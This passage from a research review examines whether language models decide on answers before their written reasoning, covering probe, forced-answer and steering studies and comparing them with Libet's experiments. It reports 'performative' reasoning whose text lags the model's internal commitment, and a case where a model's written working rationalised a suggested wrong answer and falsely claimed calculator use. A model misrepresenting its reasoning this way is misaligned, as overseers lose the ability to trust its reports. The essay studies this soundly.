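On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the reader couldn't identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with much lower accuracy and improved more gradually. The table compares the reader's rate of improvement with that of the probe and of the forced answers, and a value near 0 means the two rates were about the same.

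| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answers compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

One MMLU question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the beginning. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

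The model's text also lags behind its forced answers when it has to act. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the smaller model GPT-OSS 20B navigate a nine-by-nine grid shown as text. It had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal, reasoning before each move left, right, up or down. The researchers forced an answer at up to 80 points in the reasoning for each of 1,276 moves.

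In the median case, the forced answer stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. For 753 of the moves, the researchers could identify a sentence in which the model explicitly settled on its move. In all but one of these cases, the forced answer had stopped changing before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

However, a model that settles on an answer early may still state it promptly. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05, across 56 combinations of model and task, between how often models commit by the midpoint of their reasoning and how closely the text tracks their internal commitment. The text can lag even further behind when a model commits late.

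### Changes of mind

Reasoning models often write things like "wait" or "let me reconsider", which would be misleading if the model's answer was already fixed. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps at which a model corrected itself, had a new insight or questioned what it had written. They then compared the MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout with the other responses. For DeepSeek-R1, the high-confidence responses contained 2 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

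So a written change of mind is some evidence that the answer was really in doubt. Such changes were about half as common in the confident responses as in those where the probe's reading shifted a lot. *Reasoning Theater* overstates this difference in its abstract, which says that they occur almost exclusively in the second group. Boppana and colleagues also found no consistent order between the written doubts and the shifts in the probe's reading, so we can't tell whether writing "wait" helps to change the answer or follows a change that has already happened.

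In another example, the change of answer was clearly real. DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the Python 2 answer, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38 of its reasoning, the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction then moved to a different answer. If the researchers had stopped at step 37, they might well have concluded that the model had settled on the Python 2 answer.

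### Sudden or gradual?

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how confident a model was in its forced answer after each sentence. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on two sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most, rather than the last change of answer.

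This rise was usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest single rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence was mostly near either its starting or its final level. The timing of the jump depended mainly on the model. Gemma reached it after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68%.

However, Scalena and colleagues kept only responses in which reasoning had made a large difference. They dropped responses where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Their results show where the jump comes when reasoning helps, but not how often it helps, because this filtering removed most of the cases in which it doesn't.

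In the grid, the same GPT-OSS 20B settled more gradually. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Okcu and colleagues also followed each decision separately, which matters because a smooth average could hide sudden jumps in single cases, just as averaging may turn irregular brain activity into a smooth readiness potential. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. These changes became rarer as the reasoning went on but never stopped completely. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference still had a 9% chance of changing again.

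The tasks may explain much of this difference. A maths problem often has one step that produces the answer, and before that step the model has little information about the answer. The grid task allows only four moves, so the model always has a plausible candidate, and each new observation about walls or the key can favour a different one.

### Why the results differ

Boppana and colleagues think early commitment depends on task difficulty, whereas Scalena and colleagues think the model family matters more. Both may be right about their own data. Scalena and colleagues dropped the easy questions, which a model can often answer without reasoning, and this probably removed much of the effect of difficulty. Boppana and colleagues kept the easy questions but compared only two large models, so they had little chance of finding differences between families. Even so, the contrast between easy and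 hard questions was much weaker in GPT-OSS than in DeepSeek-R1.

Difficulty also depends on the model. When Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe predicted the answer less accurately at the start of the reasoning. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. Small models may have to work out answers that the largest model can recall from memory.

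Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues studied sixteen models on four sets of maths and science questions and found that, by their measure, about 64% of the variance in commitment time came from differences between responses by the same model on the same set of questions. Differences between models accounted for about 16% and differences between tasks for about 3%, with the rest due to particular combinations of model and task. The tasks may have been too similar to show the full effect of difficulty, but an average for one model on one task is still a poor guide to when the model commits in any single response.

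Training can reverse the effect of difficulty. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on a number game with puzzles such as making 936 from 467, 55 and 524. The training rewarded correct answers regardless of how the models reached them. Early confidence became more common as the puzzles got harder, even though early guesses on hard puzzles would rarely be right. Gai and colleagues' explanation is that the models rarely made step-by-step progress on hard puzzles in the first place, so the training had little of it to reward.

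GPT-OSS 20B leaned towards moving right in the grid before it had reasoned about the move. When it moved right, it settled on that move a median of 39% of the way through its reasoning, compared with 61% when it moved down. Some early commitments may therefore be defaults that the reasoning never overturned.

### Does the reasoning before the commitment point do real work?

Forced answering itself provides good evidence that the reasoning affects the answer. From one cut to the next, the researchers only add another sentence of the model's reasoning, so if the model's most likely answer changes, that sentence caused the change. In the invented example, the fifth sentence changed the answer from B to D. Inertness is therefore false for any response whose forced answer really changes during the reasoning.

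Reasoning can also make answers much better. According to *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, removing all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 60 percentage points on the maths problems and 15 points on the multiple-choice questions. Stopping the reasoning once a probe predicted that the answer would no longer change saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

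But an extra sentence also gives the model more tokens to compute with, so its content might not matter. To test this, Scalena and colleagues altered the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on 2025 AIME problems, adding or subtracting up to 5. In one condition, they kept the reasoning only up to the jump in confidence and altered numbers in that part. In the other, they kept all of the reasoning and altered numbers only after the jump.

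| Share of numbers altered | Answer survived when the changes came before the jump | Answer survived when they came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The content of the early reasoning matters, because wrong numbers there often changed the answer. The comparison between the two columns is not entirely fair, though, because the model could still see the correct earlier working when the changes came after the jump, but had no later text in which it might have caught the mistake when they came before it. Altering half of the numbers after the jump changed the answer in 28% of runs. The model was therefore still using that text, at least when it contradicted what came before, although Scalena and colleagues describe it as epiphenomenal.

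Okcu and colleagues changed the reasoning more drastically by giving GPT-OSS 20B the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model mostly followed the reasoning, assigning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with it and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that grid. This was true whether they used the first 10% of the reasoning or the first 90%.

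In another test, the researchers added one sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model's probability for its eventual move was below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested one. Even when the probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed its preference in only about 10% of cases. But they forced an answer immediately after the added sentence, so the model had no chance to check the suggestion against the grid and reject it.

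Editing the activations worked much less well. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at the last twelve tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the intended move in 21% of cases. Other edits might have worked better, but in this experiment the written text affected the move far more than the activations the researchers edited.

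Gai and colleagues found more logical flaws in responses where the model was confident early. On a set of common-sense questions, these responses had 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 where confidence built up gradually, though on three other sets the difference was only 10 to 30%. They used another language model to judge the responses, and it wasn't always reliable. In one example, it reported a contradiction where there was none. The question was which idea a man called James would dislike, and the model being tested wrote that James would favour one option and then chose another.

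Their training experiment is more convincing. They rewarded models for becoming confident gradually and penalised them for starting out confident. On hard versions of the number game, accuracy rose by 42 percentage points, to about three times the level ordinary training achieved. If reasoning before the commitment point contributed nothing, encouraging models to commit later should not have improved their accuracy.

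The reasoning after the commitment point is harder to assess. Much of what models write after they settle looks like checking, which would change the answer only if the model found a mistake. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences beginning with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the jump in confidence as before it. They warn against concluding that this text is useless, since forced answers can't show what else it might do. To test whether the checking works, researchers would have to put a mistake into the earlier reasoning, let the model continue freely, and see whether it corrects its answer.

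## Does a readable answer amount to a decision?

Written reasoning often changes a model's answer, but on easy questions a probe can predict the answer before the model writes any reasoning. According to the identity claim, the probe has found the model's decision. But it might have found only clues in the question, or a leaning that the reasoning could still reverse.

### Some predictability is guaranteed

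A model computes its answer from the prompt, so the prompt must contain clues to the answer. If a question mentions an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, a reader can predict, without looking inside the model, that it will call this an anachronism. Once the model has processed the prompt, its activations contain these clues too, and a probe can use them to predict the answer whether or not the model has settled on one.

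Cox and colleagues call a general concept such as "implausible" the pre-committed answer when its activation is enough for an observer to infer what the model will say. That is a low bar, because an observer can often predict a choice before anyone has made it. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, calls the activations just before the first output token an "intention state" but denies that models have intentions in the conscious sense, and neither this label nor "pre-committed answer" is evidence of a decision.

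Random sampling also limits how well an early reading can predict the answer. Suppose researchers run one prompt 100 times with random sampling, and the model answers yes 90 times and no 10 times. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, so a probe makes the same prediction every time. Its best prediction is yes, which is right in 90% of runs. A better probe wouldn't help, because nothing yet distinguishes the runs that will end in yes from those that will end in no. If *p* is the share of runs that end in yes, the highest possible accuracy for that prompt is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger.

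The AUC has a similar limit. If half of the prompts lead to yes in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%, no early probe can get an AUC above 0.9 on average. Cox and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.988 on Anachronisms, so the models must have given almost the same answers every time, even with random sampling. Variation between runs may partly explain the lower scores on Logical Deduction, and running each prompt many times would measure that variation.

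Reaching the limit doesn't show that the model had made a decision either. In the example, it might have decided on yes in all 100 runs and reversed that decision in ten, or it might only have been more likely to answer yes than no. A coin weighted to land heads nine times in ten is just as predictable, even though nothing has been decided before the toss.

### Could the question alone predict the answer?

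*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats two simpler predictors. One always guesses the most common answer. The other is a classifier trained only on the words of the question, not on the model's activations.

Cox and colleagues' main results don't include a predictor that sees only the question. Their probes may have detected that the model had worked out the answer, or the probes may have relied partly on giveaway words like "iPhone". The steering results show that the probe direction can affect the answer, but they don't show how much of the probes' success came from such words.

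*Why2Speak* compared a probe with a classifier that used only the text, on a model deciding whether to join a conversation. Before the model reasoned, the probe's AUC was 0.664 and the text classifier's was 0.631, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in either figure. With reasoning switched off, the probe easily outperformed the text classifier, so the test can detect an early decision.

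The probe in this comparison could have done well just by distinguishing two kinds of conversation, because the conversations that called for the model to speak came from specially written scenarios, while many of the others were ordinary dialogue. When the researchers tested it on conversations of the same kind, most of its early advantage disappeared. On complete conversations rather than short extracts, however, the early activations did modestly better than the text, so the result depends partly on the material.

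The early activations did contain information about the situation. A probe identified which of five kinds of help a conversation needed, such as a factual correction or missing data, about 51% of the time before the reasoning and 34% after it, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probe for the decision to speak stayed about as accurate as predictions from the text alone until at least three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. This fits a model that first represents the problem and only later decides what to do about it.

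Word counts are a weak standard, though. A classifier based on them can't track an argument or detect when "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. A second language model could predict many of the first model's answers by answering the same questions, without access to the first model's activations. A probe that beats word counts therefore shows only that the first model has processed the question.

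### The model's answer or the correct one?

A probe might also detect the correct answer rather than the model's own. An accurate model usually gives the correct answer, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would still seem to predict the model's choices.

Cox and colleagues' results largely rule out the possibility that the probe learned only the correct answers, at least for one of their tasks. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the Anachronisms questions right after reasoning, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. Such a probe would have failed on most of the model's mistakes and could not have come close to that score. The probe must have picked up something specific to the model, including whatever led it to the wrong answers.

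Activations may also contain information about whether an answer is likely to be right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested responses that had not stated an answer after 48 tokens of reasoning. A probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, although only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. Its author also tested whether the visible text or the question's difficulty could explain the result. Probes for the answer itself need the same checks, because a model may answer easy questions more consistently and also favour one answer on them.

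### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful enough probe can solve a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the input word. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

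| Kind of probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two kinds of probe did equally well on the real task, but the neural network was much better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about what ELMo's activations contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. In the control task, "love" always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In the real task it can be a noun or a verb, and this difference may matter.

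This problem is less serious for Cox and colleagues, who used linear probes and tested them on new questions. Memorising the answer to one question doesn't help with another unless the questions share clues. But probes with many inputs and few examples can still overfit. Vera used tens of thousands of activations for each of only 200 questions, and in several cases the probes did much better on the training questions than on new ones.

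A probe on activations from within the reasoning can also use their position as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the labels among activations from the same position. Its probes still outperformed the shuffled-label versions, so they relied on more than position.

### The next name or the final answer?

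Suppose a model is working out which of five people has a key. It is about to write that Ben can't have it, and it will later conclude that Carla does. Just before it writes "Ben", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe that finds a name at this point may have found the one the model is about to mention rather than its final answer.

Hyojung Han, Jongmin Kim and Seung-Hun Jeon tested whether a readable answer amounts to a decision in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They had models reason in writing before answering artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once, in the same role, so that no superficial clue gives away the answer. The researchers took the activations from just before a model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same kind on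 these activations, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and one to predict its final answer.

| Model | Next candidate named (chance level) | Final answer (chance level) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The models went on to give the correct answer in all of these runs, but the probe for the final answer did little better than chance. In Qwen3.5-4B, it became accurate only just before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after the answer.

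To test whether the probe was too weak to find a final answer, the researchers added an artificial signal for the correct answer to Qwen3.5-4B's activations. The probe was right 97.5% of the time with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 22.1% with no signal added. So the probe could detect a fairly weak signal of this kind, but the model might still have represented its answer more faintly or in some other form.

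In another test, Han and colleagues took the activations at one layer from just before the model named one candidate and copied them to the point just before it was due to name another. The model named the copied candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they copied nothing. Evidently, what a model is about to write can change without affecting its conclusion. They treat this test as exploratory because they had not decided in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as none. An earlier attempt at steering had also failed its own check, changing none of 400 answers, so they draw no conclusion about what causes the model's decision.

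They then found the opposite pattern in a reasoning model. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and this time the probes could combine the activations from all the tokens so far. At points where the next option mentioned was not the final answer, the probe for the final answer was 63 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, compared with 23 points for the probe for the next option. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting the correct answer.

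The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and probes, so it is unclear why they disagree. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both tasks, but some probes failed to train on the puzzles. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B also showed the second pattern on MMLU at one of the two layers tested, so the difference between models probably isn't the whole explanation. The kind of question may matter more, because a model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question but has to work out the answer to a puzzle.

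The researchers claim that a readable answer is not enough to show when a model decided, and they apply this to the Qwen3-8B result too. They don't claim that models have no early information about their answers, or that probes usually find the next word.

This problem mostly affects probes used during or just after the reasoning. At the end of the prompt, a model is about to write the first words of its reasoning, which usually don't include the answer, so the next word can't easily explain Cox and colleagues' early predictions. But it could explain the late jump in *Why2Speak*, so that jump doesn't show exactly when the model decided. The lack of a readable decision earlier on is still informative.

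### How far ahead do models plan?

If a model decided on its answer early and wrote its reasoning to fit, its activations should contain information about where the reasoning was going. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in 12 tasks. They trained small networks to predict the final answer from the activations at each token, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the tasks.

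One task was to determine whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. Near the end of the count, the smaller model's activations gave the correct answer an average probability of about 0.5, which is no better than a guess. The probability jumped to 0.97 only after the model had counted the last digit. Any of the remaining digits could reverse the answer, and the model apparently didn't look ahead at them.

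On common-sense and general knowledge questions, a probe could partly read the final answer from the model's activations at the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost all tasks, this early reading was correct less often than the model's own answers without reasoning. Xu and colleagues call it a coarse gist rather than a precise plan. The probe may have missed some of what the activations contained, so its errors don't prove that the model had only a gist. Even so, Xu and colleagues could use the early reading to decide when Qwen3-32B should skip its reasoning. When it did so only at high probe confidence, it skipped reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions and none of the counting ones, and its average accuracy across all tasks barely changed.

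They also tried to predict the length of the reasoning from early activations. This seemed to work on the counting task, but a longer list takes longer to count, and its length is visible in the prompt. On a task where the length of the reasoning depended on the path between two points in a network, early activations predicted it poorly. The activations that seemed to show a plan on the counting task therefore probably reflected another clue from the question.

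### Measuring commitment without a probe

A model assigns a probability to any continuation of its text, so researchers can measure which answer it favours without training a probe. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method with Qwen3-4B, mostly on questions about whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in five lines: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the other two, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of yes or no.

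At each token before the verdict, they calculated the probability that the model would continue straight to "Verdict: yes" and the probability that it would continue straight to "Verdict: no". Their measure is the log-odds:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the probabilities of yes and no are 0.04 and 0.005, yes is eight times as likely as no, and δ is about 2.1. A positive δ means yes is more likely, and a negative one means no is. The researchers set a threshold of 2, at which the more likely verdict has about 88% of the probability shared between the two.

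They defined the commitment time as the first token at which δ favours the model's eventual answer by at least 2 and after which it never switches sides. The lead is the number of tokens from then until the answer appears. Suppose a model works out whether 3 + 8 + 6 + 5 is even and gives these invented readings:

| Line just completed | First sum: 11 | Second sum: 11 | Total: 22 | "Even" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
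| δ | −2.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 9 |

The model finally answers yes, so it committed when it wrote the total. The first reading favoured no by more than the threshold, but it doesn't count as a commitment because the model later switched. If δ had stayed negative and the model had answered no, the same reading would have marked a commitment.

Zhang and colleagues found positive leads in every version of the task, but shorter ones when they repeated the experiment with stricter formatting. The last column shows how often a simple rule predicted the model's answer without hindsight. The rule stopped at the first reading of at least 2 in either direction, as long as the last few readings were on the same side.

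| Task | Average lead | Average lead with stricter formatting | Rule without hindsight was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 tokens | 3.5 tokens | 52% |
| Same question, different wording | 19.7 tokens | 4.7 tokens | 52% |
| Same question, "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 tokens | 4.2 tokens | 51% |
| Is one sum larger than the other? | 31.1 tokens | 13.7 tokens | 95% |

The leads for the first three tasks are weaker evidence of an early decision than they seem. In the original template, the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, which reveals the answer. A lead of three or four tokens may mean only that yes becomes the more likely answer once the model has written "even". A longer lead could begin after the model has written the total, whose last digit determines the answer. In either case, the model would have done the relevant reasoning before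 it committed to an answer.

The rule without hindsight did no better than a coin toss on these three tasks. It usually stopped almost as soon as the model began to write, so the model often strongly favoured one verdict at the start but was about equally likely to give the other in the end. On average, δ switched sides between two and seven times before the verdict. The rule did much better when the question was which of two sums was larger, perhaps because the model could often identify the larger sum immediately. When Zhang and colleagues tuned rules on some of the runs with stricter formatting, the rules predicted the answers in other runs 90 to 100% of the time. For the questions about even sums, however, the tuned rules stopped only when the response was at least 65% complete.

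The researchers also explain why rerunning a model can produce false evidence of commitment. Their model always chose the most likely next token, without random sampling. If they stopped it at any point, even before it had written any reasoning, and let it continue, it would write the same remaining text and reach the same answer. By this test, the model would have committed before it started, even on a problem it could solve only by working through every step. The test can be informative only if the continuations can differ, as they do in Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues' experiments with repeated random sampling.

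Finally, Zhang and colleagues steered the model's activations to try to change δ. At the strongest setting, δ moved in the intended direction 68% of the time, but by an average of only 0.115, when it needed to move about 2.6 on average to switch sides. The favoured verdict changed in 1.6% of cases, and no final answers changed in a small follow-up test. A shift this small could hardly have changed many answers, so the results don't show that the model's early preference has no effect, but they also provide no evidence that changing the preference changes the answer.

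### Hindsight in models and in brains

The definition of commitment time has a problem similar to one in research on the readiness potential (RP). Researchers find the RP by averaging the brain activity that precedes movements, and they find a commitment time by looking back from the model's answer to the last point at which it favoured a different one. Both methods use the outcome to select what came before, so what they select always seems to lead to that outcome.

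A game of nine fair coin tosses, in which whichever side comes up more often wins, shows how misleading this can be. In every game there is some toss after which the eventual winner stays ahead, and we could call that toss the point of commitment. It comes by the fifth toss in 57% of games, and it is the first toss in 27%. But the later tosses are still fair, so betting on whichever side leads after the first toss would win only 64% of the time.

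The two methods go wrong in somewhat different ways. The readiness potential is an average, and its smooth ramp may not exist in any single trial. A commitment time comes from a single run, and the model's top answer did stay the same from then on, but that doesn't show that it had to. The commitment point in forced answering has the same weakness.

This is easier to correct in models. Researchers can return to the supposed moment of commitment, let the model continue many times with random sampling, and count how often it keeps its answer. They can't rerun a person's brain from half a second before a movement, so the nearest equivalent is to compare stretches of brain activity that end in a movement with similar stretches that don't. When the Chapman researchers did that, most of the apparent early prediction disappeared, much as Zhang and colleagues' simple rule failed on the questions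 about even sums.

### What a convincing study would need

To show that a model decides before it reasons, researchers would need to combine several controls that existing studies have mostly used separately:

- **Repeated runs.** They should run each prompt many times and compare the probe with the best score that the variation between runs allows.
- **Predictions from the question.** The probe should beat a classifier that sees only the text, and ideally a capable language model as well.
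- **Wrong answers.** The questions should include enough mistakes to distinguish the model's answer from the correct one.
- **The next word.** During the reasoning, a second probe at the same position should predict which candidate the model will name next.
- **No hindsight.** They should fix a rule for detecting commitment in advance and test it on new runs, using only what the model has done so far.
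- **A change to the early signal alone.** They should steer only at the end of the prompt and compare the results with random changes of the same size.

Even a study with all these controls might find only a strong leaning. Once Maria decides to read the novel, she normally stops weighing it against the film and would need a new reason to reconsider. Researchers could look for a similar change in a model by testing whether changing its answer takes a stronger argument after the supposed decision than before. Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment comes close to this test. The model was somewhat harder to sway when it was more confident, but one added sentence still changed its move more than half the time when it was at least 95% confident, which we would not expect if it had already decided.

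## Is written reasoning to a model what conscious will is to a person?

A finding that a model had decided before it wrote its reasoning would match Libet's result only if written reasoning plays the same part in a model as awareness of wanting to move plays in a person. The table compares Libet's experiment with the studies in which probes at the end of the prompt predicted a model's answer.

| | Libet's experiment | Model studies |
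|---|---|---|
| Early marker | The averaged readiness potential (RP) | An answer that a probe can predict from the activations |
| Later event | Awareness of wanting to move | Written reasoning |
| How researchers time the later event | Participants report a clock position (W) | The text itself shows where the reasoning starts and ends |
| Typical lead | About 350 ms before W, for unplanned movements | One token before the reasoning starts, and often hundreds before the answer |
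| Control condition | Pulses on the hand, to check the timing reports | Questions with the opposite answer, and steering in random or unrelated directions |
| Intervention | None at first; later researchers used magnetic pulses and delayed feedback | Steering, and removing or rewriting the reasoning |

The leads are hard to compare because they have different units (milliseconds and tokens) and measure different things. Libet treated awareness of wanting to move as a single event, so his lead measures how late that awareness came. Written reasoning is a process that begins right after the prompt. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments, it averaged about 160 to 1,060 tokens without steering, depending on the model and the group of questions. A model that wrote twice as much would have twice the lead over its final answer without having settled on that answer any sooner.

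The model studies have better controls. Libet's experiment left open how often a readiness potential (RP) forms without a movement, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). In the model studies, researchers test probes on some questions with one answer and some with the other.

### An urge to move and an answer to a question

Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so W could only be the time they became aware of an urge or a decision. A model's written reasoning contains considerations for and against an answer, so its closest human counterpart is Maria thinking about her library book, rather than noticing that she has decided.

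Most of the questions in the model studies also have a right answer. If someone tells Maria that a soldier used an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, she knows at once that this is wrong, and she could spend a minute explaining why. Her explanation comes after her judgement, but we wouldn't call it a sham. We also wouldn't normally say she had decided anything, because she was working out what was true, not what to do.

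Choosing whether to call a tool is more like a decision in Mele's sense. But each When2Call question has a correct response, so the early signal may reflect good reasons already in the prompt, whereas Libet's early signal could not have reflected any such reason.

### Written reasoning feeds back into the model

Forced answering shows that written reasoning can change a model's answer. Libet's critics and defenders disagree about whether awareness has any such effect on action.

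In this respect, written reasoning is more like notes on paper. Suppose Maria lists the advantages of two job offers and then reads the list over. The list can affect her choice even if it leaves out her real motive, and a friend could test whether it does by secretly changing a line. But the list is separate from her awareness of choosing, so the test wouldn't show whether that awareness affects her choice.

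Awareness might feed back into decisions too. Gillon (2025), in *A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds*, proposes that an unconscious part of the mind makes decisions, but that conscious states feed into it and into memory. If so, awareness that comes too late to affect one wrist movement could still affect the next, which would make awareness more like written reasoning. Libet's experiment didn't test this proposal.

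### Working something out before writing

A model can also work things out without writing them down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas internally, without writing it, and answered "Austin". When they replaced this representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the unwritten step had helped produce the answer.

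They also had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" as a possible ending, and the line did end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation at the line break, the model ended the line in "habit" instead. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite the rhyming result as evidence that models commit to words before writing them. But "rabbit" also rhymed and suited a poem about a carrot, so the early choice reflected what the line needed, even though the model had written nothing about it.

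In other examples from the same research, the model's written reasoning misrepresented how it reached its answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a test in which researchers gave the model a difficult calculation with a suggested answer and asked it to check the result. Its written working justified the wrong answer, while its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. Without a suggested answer, it guessed but wrote that it had used a calculator.

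A model may reach an answer before it writes the text through sensible inference, someone else's suggestion or a guess. A probe that predicts the answer doesn't distinguish between these. The answer would also come before deliberation only if the model had done nothing comparable to weighing the options.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it writes its first token. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that a model's activations did not reveal the result of a count until the model had nearly finished counting. It is plausible that a model can answer a question about Dallas without writing out its reasoning, but much less plausible that it can do a long calculation that way.

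It is still unclear whether models silently weigh considerations before a tool call. In the "Baby Shark" example, researchers could look for a representation of the fact that no available tool plays music. If changing that representation at the end of the prompt also changed the early signal for a tool call, the signal would depend on that fact, as a decision made for a reason should.

### When the answer settles before the text in front of it

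Diffusion language models show especially clearly that a model needn't work out a text in the order it is read. An ordinary model writes from left to right. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions and redoes the rest. It can therefore finalize an answer at the end of a response before the reasoning that precedes it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, measured how early the correct answer became the top guess of the language model LLaDA-8B on school maths problems. They looked only at responses that ended with the correct answer. When the model filled in blocks of text one after another, keeping its most confident guesses, the correct answer had become its top guess by the halfway step in 24% of these responses. When it filled in positions in random order across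 the whole response, the figure was 97%.

These percentages are based on when the correct answer first appeared, and the model could have dropped it afterwards. But Li and colleagues found that answer tokens changed less often than the surrounding reasoning and tended to settle earlier. Someone reading only the finished response would see an argument followed by its conclusion, although the model had often reached the conclusion first.

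Even so, a rough version of the reasoning could have influenced the answer before either was final, because the model revises its guesses for both together. To test this, researchers would have to change the unfinished reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Can a model report when it settled on an answer?

The closest equivalent of W would be a model's report of when it settled on its answer. Nobody seems to have compared such reports with the commitment points found by forced answering.

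In the grid task, Okcu and colleagues counted 29 places where GPT-OSS 20B named a direction as its answer before the commitment point, and 1,751 after it. But naming an answer isn't the same as reporting when it was chosen. If Maria says "I'll read the novel", she tells us her choice but not when she made it.

A model may also report a choice that it hasn't made. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which a chatbot is asked to pick rock, paper or scissors silently and to say when it has chosen. The chatbot replies that it has. If it has chosen, one option should now be much more likely than the others. If all three are about equally likely, it hasn't made a choice, despite its reply.

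The paper goes further and counts something as a thought only if it is hidden and the visible input doesn't fully determine it. This seems too strict. If Maria silently works out 17 times 24, the question determines the correct result, but she still has to think.

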